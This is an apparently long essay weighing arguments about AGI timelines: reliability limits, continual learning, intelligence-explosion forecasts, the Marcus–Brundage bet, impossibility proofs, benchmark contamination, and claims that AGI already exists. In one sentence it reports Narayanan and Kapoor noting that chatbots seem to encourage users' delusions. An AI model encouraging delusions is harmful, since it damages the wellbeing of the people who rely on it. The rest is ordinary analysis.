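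AI looks weaker in the physical world. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He has little enthusiasm for LeCun's view, yet he chose laundry as next year's milestone, which suggests that robots have far to go. This is a serious obstacle to AGI if the term means machines that do every job, but a much smaller one if it covers only mental work. LeCun would answer that sound reasoning of any kind needs a world model, but recent results in programming and mathematics make that harder to believe.

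### Reliability on unfamiliar problems

Marcus's main complaint is that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data and become unreliable further away. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) gives a small example. Suppose someone trains a simple network to copy binary numbers, with one output unit for each digit, but uses only even numbers in training. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit learns to always produce 0. Given 0111 (seven), the network answers 0110 (six). A person would see that the rule is "copy the input" and apply it to any number.

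On this view, scaling covers more cases by adding examples, but the network still never learns the rule. Marcus wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. According to the headline of one of his February 2025 columns, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, the most underreported story in AI is that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI".

Modern LLMs copy numbers without trouble, so the toy network doesn't show what they can do. The unreliability is easier to see in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, succeed on their own at internal jobs. In one breakdown, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the software that serves models to users. This unevenness fits Marcus's account but doesn't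 confirm it, since some of these jobs may be harder than others.

Karpathy's experience at Tesla suggests why unreliability could take years to fix. He describes a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and going to 99.9% takes as much again. A demonstration that works nine times out of ten can therefore come many years before a product people can trust.

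A newer version of the objection concerns how companies train models. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

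In November 2026, METR extended its tests of AI models to longer and more open-ended work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks needing judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so that failure is directly relevant to how soon AI could run its own research, although a couple of tasks can't establish a general limit.

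### Learning on the job

Karpathy lists continual learning among the abilities that AI agents lack. A developer trains a model, freezes its parameters and releases it. What a user tells the model stays in its context, the text it can draw on while it works, and does not change the parameters. Karpathy compares the model to a person who never gets the sleep that turns a day's experience into lasting knowledge.

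The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the same objection in 2025 with the example of learning the saxophone. Students normally learn by playing, hearing what they did wrong and trying again. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away after one mistake and gives the next beginner written notes on what went wrong. No beginner would play well just from reading the notes, however good they became.

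Making the model larger doesn't help, because its parameters would still be frozen. A longer context only makes room for more notes. Developers could keep training the model while people use it, but neural networks trained this way tend to overwrite what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Current products mostly work around the gap by saving notes and files.

METR's time horizons are weak evidence about this ability, because its tasks never reward a model for what it might have learned in six months on the job. A model could reach very long horizons and still lack something that makes an experienced employee valuable. The blogger Scott Alexander expects AGI fairly soon, but in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* he lists reasons it might come late, including the possibility that scratchpads can't make up for missing memory.

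Patel has become less confident that AGI is far off. By November 2026 he was telling guests that he had argued that extreme superintelligence could come soon.

### Whether AI could supply what it lacks

Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledges such gaps in current systems, but he told Patel that limitations such as needing far more data than people do will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has fully automated AI research. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. If he is right, human researchers only have to build an AI that can solve continual learning and world models, rather than solve them themselves.

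In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil rejects this without claiming that AI progress has stalled. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI companies' computing power and real-world data stay fixed, but better AI uses them more efficiently to produce still better AI, and the loop continues long enough to fit, for example, ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this and puts the chance over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel summarises the gap as about 20% against more than 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

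That gap is smaller than their dates suggest, because a moderate disagreement about the chance of an early intelligence explosion can move a median forecast by more than a decade. Suppose that an intelligence explosion would lead to full automation almost at once. Erdil would then give full automation about a 20% chance before 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040. If he thought an early explosion was 30 percentage points more likely, his median would move from 2040 to before 2029.

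Erdil's timelines have also moved closer to Kokotajlo's. In an earlier episode, Patel introduced Erdil as someone with timelines of 2045 or later who did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. Erdil told Epoch AI, where he used to work on forecasts, that when he had a discussion with Kokotajlo and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in November 2023, his timelines were roughly three times as long as Cotra's, and hers were roughly three times as long as Kokotajlo's.

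The best outside evidence doesn't settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what to make of it. Kokotajlo would expect the pace of research to double at the start of an explosion, but a doubling is also compatible with Erdil's view, since a speed-up can happen once and then fade.

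Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both think even the lower probability is high enough that governments need a serious plan. For Erdil, "far off" means fourteen years, with a one-in-five chance of something much sooner. His view has little in common with the view that AGI is a century away and nobody needs to prepare.

### Capable machines and slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow. They argue that AI will change society over decades, through the same processes as earlier inventions, and that people can steer it along the way. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

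*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of a method from the products people build with it and from diffusion, the spread of those products into actual use. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new LLM is an invention, a better legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides on the paper, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products", because tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. Diffusion takes more time because a law firm has to decide who checks the tool's work, who is liable for its mistakes, and what to do with junior staff who used to do the research.

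Their central comparison is with electrification. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around a central shaft. This required new buildings and training, which is why the productivity gains took decades.

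The comparison with electricity explains well why a firm that adds a chatbot to its old procedures may gain little. But AI could spread faster than electricity did, because a capable enough AI could help a firm reorganise around it, which an electric motor couldn't do. An AI that can do an entire job might also replace a person without the firm having to reorganise at all. Nobody has built such a system yet, so the comparison describes today's tools better than it would describe AGI.

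Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI's arrival, and a 50% chance that it will within ten. He compares this with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He says AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, including the revenue of the companies that sell it.

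Slow diffusion also does little to prevent an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can use their own inventions immediately. Even if a hospital needs ten years to adopt a tool, the tool could speed up AI research long before then. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers, up 62% in a month. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. When OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%.

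Narayanan and Kapoor answer that some knowledge comes only from practice in the world. A self-driving car has to learn on real roads, where safety limits how fast its makers can collect experience. Slow deployment will also slow the growth of capability if much of human work is like driving, but not if most of it is like programming.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that slow change will be predictable or harmless. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that the spread of AI companions and of delusions that chatbots seem to encourage surprised most observers.

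### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have been right about some forecasts. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, offered to bet against him, and the technology investor Damion Hankejh raised the stake to $10 million. No such system had appeared by the end of 2025.

Forecasts that treated a particular test as a lasting barrier have done much worse. François Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 as a set of puzzles that scaling alone should not solve. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The designers removed puzzles that a computer could solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules, and kept ones in which several rules interact or a rule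 changes with its context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

In May 2025 leading models scored about 3%. In September 2026 OpenAI's own table gave Astra 95%. That is a company's figure for its own product, but even a heavy discount would leave an enormous gain in sixteen months. (ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with unfamiliar games, is its successor.)

A sceptic can fairly say that companies not only scaled up their models but also improved the training that teaches them to reason at length, and let them use more computing power on each puzzle. So the claim that larger models alone wouldn't solve the puzzles may well have been true, but it was a poor guide to when AI would solve them. Similarly, the AAAI panel's finding that most respondents doubted scaling doesn't support any conclusion about when AGI will arrive.

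Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, says in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025, a quarter of surveyed experts gave AI no more than about a 30% chance of solving any of these problems by 2040. Mowshowitz adds that the proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that Claude has helped cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one commentator's account, and a human mathematician shared the work, so how much credit the AI deserves is open to argument.

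Kokotajlo was surprised by the pace too. He had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that followed, thezvi reports.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

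| | Task | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and plot | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Answer similar questions about new novels, going beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the *New York Times*, without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult |
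| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking with a non-expert | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Best in the world |
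| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Best in the world |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Best in the world |
| 10 | Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check | Best in the world |

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel of judges they both accept will decide the outcome, which may take months. The tasks must be feasible at modest cost, with $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort per task as a guide. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The test for task 10 came out of a discussion between the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about the task, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had first framed it.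 The AI must succeed on all 20 papers in the test, which come from different areas of mathematics.

The loser of the bet gives money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. On those stakes alone, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair. But both have promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

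The bet has about a year left, and the evidence is mixed. Task 10 looks much easier than it did, if Claude can help turn a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into Lean. On task 9, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computation per problem. The judges would have to decide whether solving known problems counts as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery. On task 4, Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, and this prediction favours Brundage.

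Marcus is probably still the favourite against Brundage, because tasks 7 and 8 both require writing of the highest quality and Mowshowitz describes AI as "remarkably bad" at writing. If AI fails those two tasks, it must succeed at all the others for Brundage to win, including Nobel-calibre science and perfectly reliable code.

A win for Marcus in his bet with Brundage would be weak evidence that AGI is far off. AI could do seven of the tasks, including making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and Marcus would still win. One commenter on the bet similarly argued that tasks 7 to 9 demand more than AGI. Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but make no such claim about what failure would show.

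### Why sceptics discount benchmarks

The usual reply to results like the one on ARC-AGI-2 is that benchmarks, including grid puzzles, are only a stand-in for useful work. A high score may also reflect familiarity with the test, including questions that leaked into the training data. Naam adds that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks. Discussing METR's new tests, Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models fell short on open-ended tasks and that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

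This reply is reasonable, but a sceptic who gives it after every high score needs to say what other evidence would count. Records of real work are the obvious candidate, and they also show rapid improvement. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. By October, the estimated success rate on the longer tasks was higher than it had been in March on the shorter ones.

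Fitting METR's type of curve to these four numbers suggests that the 50% time horizon doubled every two and a half to five months, which is about the pace METR found. The estimate is very rough, and the mix of tasks may have changed over the period, but it conflicts with Naam's conclusion that OpenAI's real-world horizon has grown slowly.

The success rate may explain the conflict. Naam measured the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, where OpenAI's horizon was only 16 minutes. The range of work that agents can sometimes do may be growing much faster than the range they can do dependably, which would fit Marcus's complaint about reliability and Karpathy's march of nines. If so, the 80% horizon on real work would test the sceptics' case better than another set of puzzles, since rapid growth there would remove much of the evidence they now rely on.

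## The case that machines will never reach AGI

People who say that machines will never think may mean that no machine will ever behave as intelligently as a person, or that a machine could behave that way without understanding anything or being conscious. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so only the first claim would rule AGI out.

John Searle's Chinese room, probably the best-known argument against thinking machines, is only about whether they can understand. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Even if he is right, he assumes that the answers are as good as a person's, so his argument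 can't show that a machine will never do a person's work.

Someone who thinks machines can't match human behaviour has to identify what would stop them. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists the possible obstacles. Human-level language might be impossible for any computer to produce, or might take impossibly long to compute. It might be impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, or too complicated for a language model to represent. Or it might not be a matter of computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are about learning, including some that seem to be about something else. The two most detailed arguments that machines can't match people also depend on claims about learning.

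### Complex systems and changing data

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued for years that AGI is mathematically impossible. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they reasoned that an AGI would have to be able to hold a human dialogue, that a program can only implement a mathematical model, and that nobody can model human dialogue mathematically. Saba (2022), reviewing their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI.

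Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a more general version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a person living in a natural and social environment.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so data about their past are a poor guide to their future.
3. Machine learning is reliable only if the data a system meets in use come from the same probability distribution as its training data.
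4. No training data can meet that condition for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings keep producing new situations.
5. Nobody can therefore build an adequate model of human intelligence, and since computers can only run models, no computer will ever have AGI.

They use "complex" to describe a system that evolves, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts, and has parts that depend on one another.

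A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. It is non-ergodic if the two averages differ. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the work of Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so the group's average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about as often as he loses, and one win and one loss together multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round, that is

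√0.9 ≈ 0.949

or a loss of about 5%. Suppose that four players start with $100 each and between them get every possible result of two rounds:

| First round | Second round | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | $225 |
| Win | Loss | $90 |
| Loss | Win | $90 |
| Loss | Loss | $36 |

Their average wealth has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

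The gamble shows how badly a group average can describe an individual, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are hard to learn. Anyone who watched enough rounds could work out the two multipliers and the odds, which never change. A process can therefore be non-ergodic and still follow fixed rules that a machine could learn from past data. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, but premise 4 still needs separate support, because non-ergodicity alone doesn't imply a changing distribution.

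Premise 3 is also too weak to support the conclusion. Learning theory uses a model's error on past data to estimate its error on future data from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, that estimate is no longer guaranteed to hold, which gives engineers good reason to worry, but the model may still work. To prove AGI impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every possible learner must fail when conditions change, not just that success isn't guaranteed.

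### Simulating a brain

A common objection is that the brain is a physical system and that computers can simulate physical systems. The strongest form of this objection relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The physicist David Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because he had shown that an ordinary one could not perfectly simulate quantum systems.

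Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that a simulation needs the right equations and the exact starting state. For a brain, this would mean measuring roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. They also argue that even a perfect simulation would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it would not predict what happens in an open environment.

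Landgrebe and Smith's point about measurement is convincing, because even if physics permits a simulation of the brain, it may be impossible for anyone to carry one out. But this obstacle is a practical one, as they accept when they call the models unobtainable "in practice". They are materialists, and they don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew the equations and the starting state. Their point about prediction is much weaker, since people can't predict an open environment either. A simulation that behaved like one competent person, mistakes included, would be as general as that person.

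Supporters of neural networks also appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a network may exist even if no training method ever finds it, and that the theorems cover only fixed functions. Both points are correct, so the theorems don't show that AGI is achievable, though they aren't evidence against it either.

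### People also learn from a limited past

Landgrebe and Smith's premises apply to people too. Someone who learned to drive in Spain has no data from icy roads in Norway, and no theorem guarantees that she will cope there, but she may well manage. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and even define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. But the brain got that ability from evolution and experience, both of which drew only on the past, so a changing world can't be enough to make intelligence impossible. They need a further reason why a brain can respond this way and a computer can't, and the reason they give is that nobody can model a whole brain.

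But an AGI doesn't have to model a brain. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) distinguishes emulating a system (doing what it does in the same way) from simulating it (getting the same results by any method). He argues that many, if not most, AI researchers aim for simulation. Human intelligence also varies from person to person, so a machine would only have to fall within the human range.

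Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. In their book, they want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which no human driver has. Rapaport thinks an important measure is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total, even if they sometimes have accidents a person would have avoided.

In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) deny that machines will ever have a will or consciousness. They compare computer models of the mind with weather forecasts because, they say, both capture only part of a complex system. But incomplete weather models still produce useful forecasts, so the comparison supports their critics at least as well. They answer that intelligence needs the whole system to work, since drugs or disease that disturb one part of the brain can badly impair a person's behaviour. This is good evidence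 about brains but much weaker evidence about machines, which might divide the work among their parts differently.

Rapaport also complains that the book shows at most that existing mathematics can't model complex systems, which leaves open whether future mathematics could. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say they don't think the human mind can create such mathematics. They may be right, but a proof of impossibility can't rest on an opinion about future mathematicians.

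### A proof that learning from human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have an actual proof. They argue that building a human-like or human-level system by machine learning is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources it takes grow so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could handle large cases. For example, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about a thousand when n is 10 and about 10³⁰ when n is 100. Their conclusion stops short of "never". They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and they conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

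They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real company. She can collect error-free examples of situations paired with what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her goal is also very modest. She needs only a small but real chance of finding a program, below some maximum length, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The program A must satisfy

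P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

where s is a situation drawn from the data, |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that people might display in that situation, and ε is a small margin. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time and the program has to do a little better than that.

The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each consisting of a string of 0s and 1s and a one-digit answer. The solver is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and has to say which. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that the puzzle is intractable.

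Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. The solver could give it the puzzle's examples, let it produce a program, and test that program on fresh examples. The solver would answer "perfect" if the program beat chance and "chance" if it didn't. After enough repetitions, the answer would very probably be right. This procedure would solve the puzzle efficiently, but the puzzle has no efficient solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist.

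The problem is what they assume about the data. They introduce Ingenia's examples as samples of human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on the puzzle's examples too, which can come from any source as long as a computer can generate them efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that human behaviour is far more orderly. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Arbitrary examples might instead come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner finds no usable pattern. A method could fail on such data and still learn very well from what people do.

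Guerzhoy shows that the proof's reasoning leads to false conclusions when applied to other tasks. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, the same mathematics implies that no machine could feasibly learn to label those photographs. Neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would even make it intractable to learn whether a picture is darker or lighter than a fixed level of grey.

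Defenders could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, including encrypting a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the key. Guerzhoy replies that it would be unnatural to expect a learner to predict such text, and that learning may become easier if the data include people's written working. He doesn't claim to show that AGI is learnable, or that nobody could repair the proof. As it stands, the proof shows that machines can't efficiently learn every pattern that a computer can efficiently produce, which computer scientists already accepted.

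In his later paper, Guerzhoy also argues that if no physical process could produce beings with human-level language in a feasible amount of time, their appearance on Earth would have been almost impossibly lucky. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that producing minds is intractable by any means. It doesn't directly address Ingenia's problem, because evolution did not work by studying records of human behaviour.

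Being human-like is also different from being generally capable. Van Rooij and colleagues expect that rigorous tests will always expose large differences between AI systems and people, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They may well be right, and the differences should worry a psychologist who wants to use an AI system as a model of the mind. But an employer who wants the accounts done correctly has no reason to care whether the system makes human mistakes.

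### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose based a different argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the human mind can't be equivalent to any such system, and therefore can't be equivalent to a computer program.

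The standard reply is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true *if the system is consistent*. The system can prove this conditional too. To do better than the system, she would have to know that it is consistent, and nobody is in a position to know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mind. People also hold contradictory beliefs, so they may not be consistent systems themselves. This reply is a more precise version of Turing's from 1950, that nobody had shown human minds to be free of such limits. And AGI would only require a machine to do as well as people, which it could do even if it were unable to prove some truths.

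### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith also have to explain why AI systems keep scoring higher on benchmarks if they are not approaching general intelligence. They answer that benchmarks are unreliable, mainly because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or answers. They acknowledge that faults in particular tests can't prove their claim, which is about every possible machine.

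Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to 12 open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of what is wrong, and writes a change. It solves the problem only if the changed code passes every hidden test. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

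OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details specific to one solution, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. The remaining flawed problems had various other faults.

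Flaws like these lower scores by making correct solutions fail. They affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those problems without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%.

OpenAI found extensive contamination, which raises scores. When it had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems, worth about six percentage points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model recalled a setting from a project's release notes that the hidden tests required but the description never mentioned. Contamination may have helped with ordinary problems too, but OpenAI did not estimate by how much.

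The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for calling the benchmark contaminated, since doing so casts doubt on rivals' scores. But OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model.

Landgrebe and Smith compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to limit leaks. When Pro was released in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on Verified. Landgrebe and Smith grant that part of this gap exists because Pro's tasks are longer and harder. A bigger problem is that the 23% figure was out of date when they cited it in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best score on Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise could also come from leaks, because those problems are public.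 In February, however, OpenAI had found that contamination was rarer and milder in Pro than in Verified, and that no model could recite a complete repair.

Tests with secret problems address the objection about leaks more directly, because a model can't have memorised answers that were never in its training data. The organisers of ARC-AGI-2 base their official scores on unpublished puzzles, and reported scores have still risen steeply. But a company can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. Landgrebe and Smith cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They also argue that no fixed set of questions, secret or not, can show how a model would cope once conditions change.

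Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail a test if researchers keep renewing it with material absent from the training data and make it hard to optimise for. Unsolved problems in mathematics come close to such a test, since there is no solution to leak. OpenAI reportedly solved 90 open problems in October 2026, which counts against the prediction if the solutions hold up. But mathematics has fixed rules, and Landgrebe and Smith are mostly concerned with situations that have none. They could accept all 90 solutions and still deny that a machine will ever handle a long negotiation in which people keep changing their minds about what they want.

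## The case that AGI already exists

In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, the first prominent case that AGI had arrived. They compared that year's language models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general. They expected people to eventually recognise the models of 2023 as the first AGI, even though the models invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic.

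They counted five kinds of generality. The models could discuss any topic people had written about online, do many different tasks, handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, work in dozens of languages, and take on new tasks from instructions alone. The last kind matters most to their argument. Earlier AI programs could do only the tasks their engineers had planned for, but a user could make up the word "equiantonyms", define it as opposites with the same number of letters, and ask one of these models for examples (such as "love" and "hate").

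Agüera y Arcas told Musser why training on text could have this effect. Predicting the next word of any passage takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so he suspects that a machine that masters language gains a much broader ability. In people, brain damage can destroy language but spare the ability to do mathematics or play chess. He thinks LLMs have no such separation between language and reasoning. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he said that LLMs are real intelligence, not an imitation of it.

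*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) put the essay in a long line of breathless predictions, and a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), dismissed it as "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves conceded that the models passed qualifying exams in law and medicine but weren't fit to practise either, because developers had often trained them on the type of question in the exam. The essay therefore makes a good case that the models of 2023 were general, but not that they matched people, which most definitions of AGI also require.

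### The argument in *Nature*

By February 2026 the models were much better. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the best ones now had human-level general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, Leon Bergen is a linguist, and David Danks works on both philosophy and data science. They informally define a system with general intelligence as one that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

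They then reject four requirements that people often add, as Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego explains. A general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since even experts have gaps in their own subject, or master everything, since no individual does. It also doesn't have to be superintelligent or work like a human brain, which is only one way to build a mind. Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too", so he is comparing the models with individual people, not with the best of humanity.

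Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly enough to pass the Turing test. In March 2025 another group at the same university found that judges in such a test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say the best LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third for AGI because hardly any human reaches it.

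Inferring intelligence from this evidence is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Nobody can look inside another person's head to check for understanding. If a stranger solves hard problems in physics, writes a decent story and gives sensible advice about a lease, the best explanation is that she is generally intelligent. She might have memorised one of the answers, but this becomes harder to believe as the tasks become more varied. Chen and colleagues want people to judge machines in the same way.

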